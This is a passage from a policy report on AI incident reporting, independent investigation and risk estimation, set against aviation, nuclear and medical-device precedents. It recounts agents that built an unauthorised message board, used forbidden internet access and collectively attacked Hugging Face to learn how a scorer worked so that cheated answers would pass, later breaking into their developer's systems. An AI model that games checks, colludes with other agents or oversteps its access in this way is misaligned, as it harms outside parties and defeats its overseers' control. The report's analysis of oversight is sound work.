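| What removes protection? | Deliberate misconduct, severe disregard of an obvious risk, or a false report | EU aviation rules, apart from the last |
| Who can still act? | Regulators that learn of the event from another source, and anyone harmed later | EU aviation rules |

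Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, courts generally cannot obtain the analyses that hospitals prepare for recognised safety organisations, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record. An agent's activity log is the equivalent of the medical record, and if courts can still obtain it, a company can't hide an event by reporting it.

If OpenAI had filed a protected report in late May about the message board and the forbidden internet access, the authority could not have fined it on the basis of that report. Hugging Face could still have sued over the July attack and demanded the logs. If OpenAI had done nothing after filing, a court could also have considered whether the company had disregarded an obvious risk.

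A pilot is a sensible way to start because nobody yet knows whether such a promise would change what AI companies report. A good test would be how often a report leads another company to find and fix the same fault. Counting reports would be a poor test because a company could file hundreds of trivial ones. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan repairs and checking that they carry them out. Otherwise, a safe harbour could leave a government with reports of problems that nobody has fixed.

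### Whistleblowers

A pilot can report a near miss to NASA without the airline's permission. An engineer at an AI company who thinks managers have wrongly dismissed a near miss has no comparable channel and usually has to rely on whistleblower law, which protects people from retaliation for disclosing danger or wrongdoing.

California's SB 53 protects some of these engineers. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporter monthly updates. But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they don't protect an engineer on a product team or a contractor who runs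 tests. They also don't protect a safety engineer who reports an incident far less serious than a catastrophe, such as the false tip to Philadelphia police.

The EU's protection covers more people. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They can report to the AI Office anonymously. But the directive only covers reports about breaches of the law, which excludes many near misses.

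Whistleblower laws are a poor substitute for a near-miss system. They require an employee to accuse an employer of something serious, at considerable personal risk, when the employee may only want to report that a permission check nearly failed. A near-miss body should accept reports directly from individuals, as NASA does, and promise not to reveal their names to the company. If only a few people knew about the near miss, the company could guess who reported it, so the body should discuss that risk with the reporter before contacting the company.

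### Reports from the public

People outside a company sometimes know about events that its staff missed, or can add details to staff reports. Wei and Heim describe the FAA's records of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, which draw on at least 11 sources and capture an estimated 91% of strikes. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. CSET recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting for AI because each misses incidents on its own.

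Most people won't think of writing to a government office. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product went to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a public authority. For an AI agent, the deployer is the equivalent of the shop. A deployer therefore needs a complaints form that anyone can use, including non-customers, and a routine for passing serious reports to the developer.

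Someone harmed by another company's agent may not know which company it belongs to. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a useful model for such cases. It takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and forwards each to the right agency. A similar office for AI could accept a report containing only a time, a copy of the message or server log, and a description of the damage. It should not require reporters to know that an agent was involved, since the Philadelphia police could not have known from the tip they received that one was.

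## Independent investigation in transport, nuclear power and AI

The organisation that files an incident report usually also holds the evidence, employs the witnesses and would pay any penalty. Even honest staff may overlook their own mistakes, and lawyers may remove facts that could support a lawsuit. Government investigators therefore examine serious transport accidents themselves, and an industry body shares lessons from each nuclear plant with the others, while AI has only voluntary versions of both.

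### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash under a 2021 standing order for vehicles with automated driving systems from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. At the time, a company had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, and had to send an update after ten days. (NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025.) Cruise met both deadlines, but neither report mentioned the dragging.

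Cruise's staff also met regulators the day after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that the staff had tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but the staff at the meetings did not describe it aloud because they expected the video to make it clear.

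California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | $500,000, under an agreement to defer prosecution | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |
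| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, which would hardly deter a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, because it could no longer run driverless taxis in California. US regulators can't halt an AI developer's internal tests this way, because a developer doesn't need a permit to run them.

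Cruise's reports would have misled NHTSA about the most important safety fault even if everything they said about the first impact had been true. An AI developer could mislead a regulator in the same way by reporting that an agent had entered another company's server but leaving out what it did there. To notice the omission, the regulator needs a second source, such as the victim's logs, or the power to inspect the developer's records.

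### How the transport board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It does not write safety rules or issue fines. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

The board soon criticized the FAA in its report on the TWA crash near Dulles that prompted NASA's reporting system. The board blamed the crew's descent, but it also found that the FAA had known for years about confusion over air traffic control terms and had not resolved it. An investigator working for the FAA would have found it harder to criticize the agency.

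The board can demand documents and testimony, enter property and examine wreckage, but these powers are only useful if somebody has kept the evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the board wanted to know who had last opened and closed the panel at the factory. Boeing could find no record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. Someone investigating an AI agent would have the same problem if the developer had deleted its logs after 30 days.

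The board invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join an investigation as "parties", because few government employees know an aircraft as well as the people who built it. The parties' engineers help collect and check facts. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The board's own staff write the analysis, and although parties can submit their own conclusions, the board decides what to publish.

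This arrangement gives a manufacturer early knowledge of the case and some influence over which facts investigators notice. The board can punish a manufacturer that abuses this position. In 2024, it restricted Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines case after Boeing discussed non-public details with reporters.

Federal law also bars people from using the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Injured people can still use much of the factual evidence that investigators collect, but they can't show a jury the board's conclusion about the probable cause. This makes it easier for engineers to help establish the cause, though it doesn't remove their employer's legal risk.

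The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot enforce its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days, and the board tracks each response and publicly labels it acceptable or unacceptable. The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five. A full investigation usually takes one to two years, but a preliminary report with basic facts often appears within about a month.

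### A warning that stayed at one reactor

An investigation helps other organisations only if they hear about it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened to release pressure and failed to close. Cooling water escaped, but a misleading instrument reading made the system appear too full, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. About 20 minutes later they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

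Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the same signs and cut back the emergency pumps. This reactor had been running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. About half the core melted.

People at both the manufacturer and the regulator had seen the danger. In February 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer recommended telling operators not to shut off the pumps too early. Another department had a technical question about the advice, nobody settled it, and the company sent its customers no new instructions before the Three Mile Island accident. An inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pursued his own concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year and reached two commissioners six days before the accident.

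The commission had received a report on the event at Davis-Besse, so a duty to report would not have prevented the later accident. A presidential inquiry found that the commission collected a great deal of information about plants but had no systematic way to search it for common dangers. A misleading reading could lead trained operators to turn off the pumps, and this more general fault was easy to overlook because a stuck valve could be treated as a maintenance problem at one plant.

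The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Its staff review events at all member plants, identify the important ones and send out recommendations. They also visit each plant to check whether it has acted on them. The institute keeps its plant ratings confidential but discusses them with the utilities' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, since another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants.

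Davis-Besse also shows the limits of this arrangement. A group of operators can spread lessons, but somebody outside it still has to check what members say. In 2002 workers at the plant found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's owner had given the regulator misleading information about its inspections and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

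### The inquiry at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, published on 26 August 2026, is the most detailed outside investigation of an agent incident so far. METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. The table compares the agreement's terms with those of an NTSB investigation.

| Question | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate? | The board or Congress | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
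| Who sets the scope? | The board | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed seven questions |
| How do investigators get evidence? | They can demand it | They could ask OpenAI for it |
| Whom can they question? | Anyone relevant, under subpoena if necessary | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Who controls publication? | The board | OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public |

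OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the agreement required. It first planned one two-day visit, then invited them back for two more of the same length. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI used a broader search to select 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier set.

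The extra data corrected the investigators' mistakes. For example, they had thought that a recurring name in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it referred to an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the cheating. A company that hands over only the evidence it considers relevant can mislead investigators without meaning to.

About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that many agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. The agents worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but expected an automated scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched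 on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

This changed the public explanation of the incident. In July, The Decoder had relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's explanation suggests other fixes as well, such as removing impossible tasks from tests. It also makes the incident look worse in one respect, because the agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help the other agents.

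Seven questions left a great deal unexamined:

- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents got into the affected systems;
- whether OpenAI investigated properly and planned adequate repairs.

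The agreed dates also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the incident, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. According to OpenAI (2026), this work covered the agents' actions in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. CrowdStrike's involvement makes the technical account more credible, but the firm was working for the company whose conduct was in question.

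OpenAI limited quotations from the agents' reasoning in METR's report and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stands by its conclusions and describes OpenAI as forthcoming. METR still depends on companies' goodwill to investigate again.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). A letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asks OpenAI whether it restricted the investigators' access to any information. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the lack of a law than to METR. No agency could compel an inquiry, so the alternative in August was OpenAI's own account.

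### Four proposals

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET paper, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a permanent, independent agency whose board would investigate the root cause of any significant AI incident and recommend safety measures based on the evidence. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, made a similar proposal after METR's report. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they suggested that investigations should open only on clear triggers, be limited to the incident and protect certain confidential information. The agency could also bring in outside experts such as METR.

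GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Approved outside teams could carry out each investigation, so governments wouldn't need a new agency. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require an outside investigation.

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, focuses on national security threats. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could help contain the incident, examine the model and internal documents, and then order all relevant developers to improve their procedures.

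In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The participating developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving monitoring.

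| Proposal | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent agency | Grows with each case, if pay attracts specialists | Strong, if separate from the regulator | Slow to set up, quick to start afterwards | A law can protect secrets and let the agency decide disputes | Highest fixed cost |
| Compulsory outside inquiries | Uses existing evaluators | Depends on who chooses, pays and edits them | Quick, if teams are ready beforehand | Needs agreed rules for each inquiry | Mostly per case |
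| National-security regime | Adds security specialists | Strong towards companies, weaker towards government | Notice within 24 hours | Strong, so the public may learn little | High, with a safety case for every frontier system |
| Sharing among developers | The best technical knowledge | Weakest | Potentially the same day | Members see the information, outsiders don't | Lowest |

#### Expertise and cost

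An agency would struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because developers pay far more than governments do. The NTSB's use of parties is a partial solution. OpenAI's engineers could explain their systems, Hugging Face's could supply the victim's records, and researchers from METR could test those explanations. The agency would still need enough specialists of its own to notice when a party was steering the investigation.

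An agency that investigated only a few serious AI incidents could be fairly small. If it employed 25 people at $400,000 each a year, including overheads, and ran five large inquiries a year, each using as much computing as METR's (worth about $400,000), it would cost $12 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the NTSB's budget of roughly $140 million. Actual costs could be much higher if the agency had to rerun large models or build secure facilities, but cost doesn't seem a strong objection to an agency with so few cases.

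#### Independence

Making an outside inquiry compulsory does little to make it independent if the developer can choose the investigators, set the dates and edit the report. A government could avoid this by choosing the team from an approved list, paying it from a levy on all developers and giving it the final say on publication.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors who already know a company's systems could start an investigation quickly. But they may be reluctant to find that their own audit missed the fault, so somebody else should investigate serious incidents.

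Ortega's agency would be independent of the companies, but it would both investigate incidents and order changes, so it might later have to investigate whether a procedure it had ordered was to blame. Aviation, one of Ortega's models, splits these jobs between the NTSB, which investigates, and the FAA, which makes the rules. Three federal AI proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. If Congress passes one of them, it should put the investigators somewhere else.

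Legislators have also proposed investigative boards. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create one to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another bill, from November. A permanent board needs a firm legal basis. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board rested on an executive order and had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

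#### Speed and the choice of cases

METR published 28 days after reaching its agreement, about as quickly as the NTSB issues a preliminary report. A full inquiry into training, safeguards and management would take longer, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Publishing in stages would help, because investigators could warn other developers as soon as they found a shared danger and publish the full explanation later. They could also order the developer on the first day to preserve evidence.

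The severity level that triggers an inquiry matters as much as the deadline. If GovAI's proposal used the US states' definition of a critical safety incident, the Hugging Face breach would probably not have led to an inquiry. Unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems, already suggested as a reportable event, would be a better trigger. The agency should also be free to investigate near misses that look unusually informative.

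Ortega's trigger would catch some warnings earlier. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not communicate without permission, the May message boards would have contradicted the claim and triggered the 24-hour deadline. But developers would write their own claims, and vague claims are hard to contradict. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released systems, although he notes that security cases could in principle cover internal use. The main model involved at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, so this limit would have excluded most of the agents.

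#### Secrecy and shared lessons

Developers need to keep some information secret, including model weights, training methods and unfixed vulnerabilities. The NTSB can disclose a company's confidential information when safety requires it, after notifying the company. An AI investigator could follow the same rule and decide what to disclose after hearing the developer's objections. Ortega's regime would probably publish less because it deals with threats to national security, and outside companies might never learn what to fix.

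Sharing among developers avoids some of these disputes because members can exchange details they would never publish. It also addresses the failure at Davis-Besse most directly. METR notes that improvised message boards have also been reported in incidents with other companies' agents, so a confidential warning from OpenAI in May could have led other developers to search their logs. This warning would seem to fit the Forum's category of dangerous capabilities, which includes model autonomy.

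The Forum reports that its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. Members don't have to share anything, and the brief describes nothing like the nuclear institute's plant visits, so a company could ignore a warning without anyone noticing. AI developers also compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 had local monopolies. The Forum wants to include more frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. Companies that deploy agents, or host the services that agents use, would need warnings too.

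The most useful combination would be a small investigative agency that has subpoena power, can call on outside experts, and must send its findings to every developer and affected company. Developers would keep sharing early warnings with each other. The agency would publish its recommendations and each company's reply, and a regulator's inspectors would check the repairs. A national-security body could handle the classified parts of a case, as long as it didn't decide alone what everyone else needed to know.

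## Using reports to estimate risk and change controls

An investigation explains one event, but a company or regulator has to combine many reports to find out whether agents are becoming safer or which control to pay for first. Simply counting the reports can give the wrong answer.

### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

The number of reports depends on four things:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

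Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which incidents could have happened, such as the number of runs. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a year and cause one incident in every 10,000 runs, or 100 in total. If the company detects 30% of them and reports 40% of those it detects, the regulator receives 12 reports. The next year, the company repairs some faults, improves its monitors and encourages staff to report. Its agents cause 50 incidents, but it detects 60% of them and reports 80% of those, so the number of reports doubles to 24 even though the number of incidents has halved.

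A regulator that saw only the totals might investigate the company just as its agents became twice as safe. Ranking developers by their number of reports would be worse, because it would reward developers that stopped looking for incidents.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. These harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations in which users sought this support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about a third, even though the number of harmful conversations grew.

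These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for errors in each number, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that chatbots had become safer per conversation while use grew, a 10% probability that they had become more harmful, and a 32% probability of no clear answer. This weakly supports an improvement, but an analyst with only the harm figures would have concluded that chatbots were getting worse.

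Comparisons between agents also depend on the unit of exposure, such as runs or actions. Suppose one agent causes 10 incidents in 100,000 runs of five actions each, and another causes 10 in 50,000 runs of 50 actions each. The second agent has twice the incident rate per run but one-fifth the rate per action. A company choosing an agent for a particular job should compare incident rates per run of that job, while a company deciding whether to restrict a tool should use the rate per use of the tool. Developers and deployers have the counts of runs and tool uses, and a regulator could ask for them once a quarter without adding anything to the incident form.

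### Estimating what nobody reported

A company can estimate what share of incidents its monitors catch by staging some. If it plants 50 harmless failures and the monitors catch 30, they probably catch between 46% and 72% of similar failures. The test provides little evidence of how well they catch kinds of failure that nobody thought to stage.

Another tool helps when a company has seen no incidents at all. Setting the earlier formula for a series of clean tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% gives an upper limit on the incident rate *p* after *n* independent runs:

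*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 30,000 runs without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 1 in 10,000 runs. An agent with that record could still have about 100 incidents a year if it runs a million times a year.

The formula assumes that the company would have noticed every incident. If it notices only 30%, the limit rises to about 1 in 3,000. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is seldom true of agents. Copies of an agent share a model, instructions and tools, so a fault in any of these can affect thousands of runs at once. If 30,000 runs took place at 300 customers, and all the runs at each customer would succeed or fail together, the company would have only 300 independent observations and an upper limit of 1 in 100. Agents can also influence each other directly, as they did when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. After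 a model update, some or all of the earlier runs no longer count as evidence.

When two channels look for incidents separately, their overlap gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose monitors find 40 incidents and customers report 30, of which 12 are the same. The monitors found 12 of the customers' 30, or 40%. If they find 40% of all incidents, the total is:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two channels together found 58 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 remain unknown. With an overlap this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish.

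For agents, the larger problem is that the channels are rarely independent. A deleted database sets off a monitor and prompts a customer complaint, while a false statement in a web form may do neither. If another 100 incidents had escaped both channels, the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200. The estimate can also be too high. If a monitor stops an agent before customers notice, the two channels will overlap less than independent channels would.

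Matching reports correctly is just as important. If anonymity kept an analyst from recognising four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. Kumar and colleagues warn against this kind of inference from public sources. They merged duplicate records in their registry of agent incidents, but their sources overlap and are not a random sample, so the number of undisclosed events can't be estimated from the duplicates.

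Searching logs directly avoids some of these assumptions. A random sample is inefficient, since at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 2,000 runs would contain an average of only 0.2 incidents. Suppose that 80 of the year's 100 incidents occur in 20,000 runs that pay new accounts. Reviewing 2,000 of those runs would turn up about eight incidents. The company should still sample some ordinary runs, in case it is wrong about which runs are riskiest.

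### What public databases show about agents

Outsiders can't see those logs, so they usually rely on public databases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories automatically, while editors at the AI Incident Database review reports that people submit. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to the AI Incident Database's records, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used 7,027 entries from the OECD monitor and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. The difference in counts reflects how the two databases collect stories at least as much as how often AI fails.

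Pustozerova and colleagues plot the OECD's monthly totals alongside agent incidents that another researcher identified. They conclude that language models and agents account for a large fraction of AI incidents, and that agent incidents are increasing. This is good evidence that agents now appear regularly in incident records. It can't show whether the average run has become more dangerous, because nobody knows how many runs there were. According to Kumar and colleagues, none of the three databases consistently records what an agent was allowed to do or which safeguard failed.

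Relying on news coverage distorts the record. Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, adds that the databases over-represent large AI companies in English-speaking countries. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that a report can take months to reach a database, and that journalists are less likely to cover technical failures in which nobody dies. A purchasing agent paying the wrong supplier is one such failure, and its owner has no reason to tell the press.

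*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, may miss harm that builds up gradually, because such harm may never produce a news story. The paper also warns that one product can generate many entries and that databases may record related events separately.

The chatbot case shows how large these effects can be. In the OECD monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found eight entries that matched their question in 2024 and 77 in 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the danger, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Their estimate of harm, described above, rose only 1.7-fold.

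Comparisons within a database can mislead too. Among Kumar and colleagues' records of generative agents that acted, 8% of those about simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may well increase risk, but these records can't establish that it does, because most of those about assistants are vulnerability disclosures or researchers' demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the whole registry the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations, the share involving real harm ranged only from 34% to 45%.

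Incident databases are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing how often it happens. One well-documented case of an agent deleting a live database is enough reason for other operators to check whether their agents could do the same.

### Compulsory reports without a denominator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a far larger collection of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. But it warns users not to calculate event rates from these reports, because nobody knows how often people used each device, many events go unreported, and a report does not prove that the device caused the harm.

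A law that required every AI company to report incidents would therefore leave the same gap unless it also required exposure data. Even then, changes in the reporting rules could distort trends. The FDA used to let some device manufacturers send summaries to a separate system that the public couldn't see. Kaiser Health News found that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the hidden system. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data. Periodic totals would suit blocked agent actions, but whoever collects the totals should publish them beside the individual reports.

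MAUDE is useful for noticing a possible problem, which someone then has to study with better data. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar role for AI incident reports. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because broad or vague requirements could swamp the system with poor data. This seems right for individual reports, but companies could reasonably be required to report the number of agent runs, since those that already bill customers for usage could supply it with little extra work.

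### From a finding to a changed control

Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk. Someone has to change a control, and in most companies that starts with the risk register, a list of what could go wrong, how likely and severe each problem is, and who is responsible for it.

Politano (2026), who writes about operational risk in finance, argues in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* that many AI risk registers confuse causes with risks. Prompt injection, for example, is a cause. The risk is the event it makes possible, such as an unauthorised payment, and the impact is the money lost. Politano allows several causes per incident but only one main event, which prevents double counting. Separating causes from events also helps managers choose controls, because a payment limit works whatever made the agent misbehave. One weakness is that the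 event categories depend partly on whether an attacker was involved, which staff may not know for days, so a first entry should be easy to correct.

At the error rate assumed earlier, the purchasing agent would misdirect 100 payments, worth €200,000 in total, over 250 working days. If the bank recovered 70% of the money, the company would lose €60,000 a year. Having staff approve the ten daily payments to new or changed accounts would cost about €12,500 a year. If staff caught 80% of the errors, the company would avoid €48,000 of those losses, so the control would save more than it costs.

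The register includes only the errors that staff notice. If staff had noticed only half of the errors, the true loss would be more than double the recorded loss, because staff would not have tried to recover the wrong payments they missed.

A figure in euros also lets executives compare the risk from agents with other risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from October 2026, describes how individual teams' risk registers can feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence", the federal term for AI, among the fields to combine.

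Suppose the €40,000 error happened because the agent took an old account number from an out-of-date invoice and skipped the approval step. The table shows what the company could change and how it could check each change.

| Part of the system | Change | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Add the event, its likely frequency and cost, and a named owner | The owner updates the figures every quarter |
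| Permissions | The payment system refuses new or changed accounts until a person approves them | A trial payment to a dummy account fails |
| Tests | The old invoice joins the tests that every new version must pass | The faulty version fails the test and the repaired one passes |
| Staff training | Approvers call the supplier on a number already on file | Staff catch most of the false invoices in a drill |

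The change to permissions matters most because it works even when the agent and the staff both make mistakes. Patient-safety specialists in the United States rank training among the weakest remedies because it relies on people to avoid mistakes. A company that responds to every incident with more training has probably not fixed much. Staff still need training here, since approval is useless if they click "yes" without looking.

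Tests should cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still send money to an out-of-date account. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise operators to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They advise using AI for this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

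It is hard to prove that a repair reduced incidents. Suppose incidents fall from ten in 100,000 runs to five in the next 100,000. If the underlying incident rate had not changed and the runs were independent, 15 incidents would split at least that favourably about 15% of the time. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is often better even without a repair. Introducing the change for half of the agents first would give a fairer comparison. For rare incidents, confirming that the control blocks the dangerous action is more practical than waiting for a difference in the totals.

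### Regulators, auditors and insurers

The EU's AI Act will require this kind of learning from providers of high-risk systems from December 2027. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. Article 9 requires them to use that data to look for new risks, adopt suitable measures and test the system against thresholds set in advance. A provider that reported an incident on time but left it out of its risk assessment would therefore still have a compliance problem.

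Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A provider could satisfy it with a chart of reports per month, which would have all the faults described above. They suggest starting with a precise question that names who or what is at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. For the purchasing agent, the question might be how many payments to new or changed accounts go to the wrong recipient each quarter. The provider would then estimate harm and exposure separately, and say so when the data are too poor to give an answer. When Mengesha and colleagues tried this themselves, cyberattacks and deepfake scams remained unclassifiable, partly because nobody records failed attacks.

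California's SB 53 places a similar duty on large frontier developers. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and review it every year. The law defines those incidents narrowly, so a developer could leave most agent failures out of the framework. A sensible developer would include them, because an agent entering a stranger's server contradicts any claim that the developer can contain it.

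Outsiders will be able to check some of this from 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could choose ten incidents and, for each, ask to see the changed permission, the new test and the name of the person who approved the repair. Some of the ten should come from a search of the logs, because the developer's own list leaves out incidents the developer failed to detect.

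For other companies, the usual guide is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It recommends that organisations track incidents, respond to them and tell the people affected. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the original four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies that have organised their records under those headings can probably keep the headings while the details change.

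Insurers have the most direct use for rates, because they set premiums from the expected number and cost of claims, but they have little data. An insurer that has seen three losses in a million runs knows only that the long-run average is probably between 0.6 and 8.8 per million, a range too wide to set a price confidently. The cost of each incident is often unknown too. *Whose Risks Count?* could not determine whether an incident missing from a company's filings had cost nothing or had an undisclosed cost.

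Some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, although a few specialists sell cover for AI errors. An insurer that offers cover could ask for the number of runs, every loss, however small, and proof of repairs. It should be careful about raising premiums after a near miss, because customers would soon stop reporting near misses. A discount for a working payment cap would encourage safety without discouraging reporting.

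### Whether reporting has reduced harm

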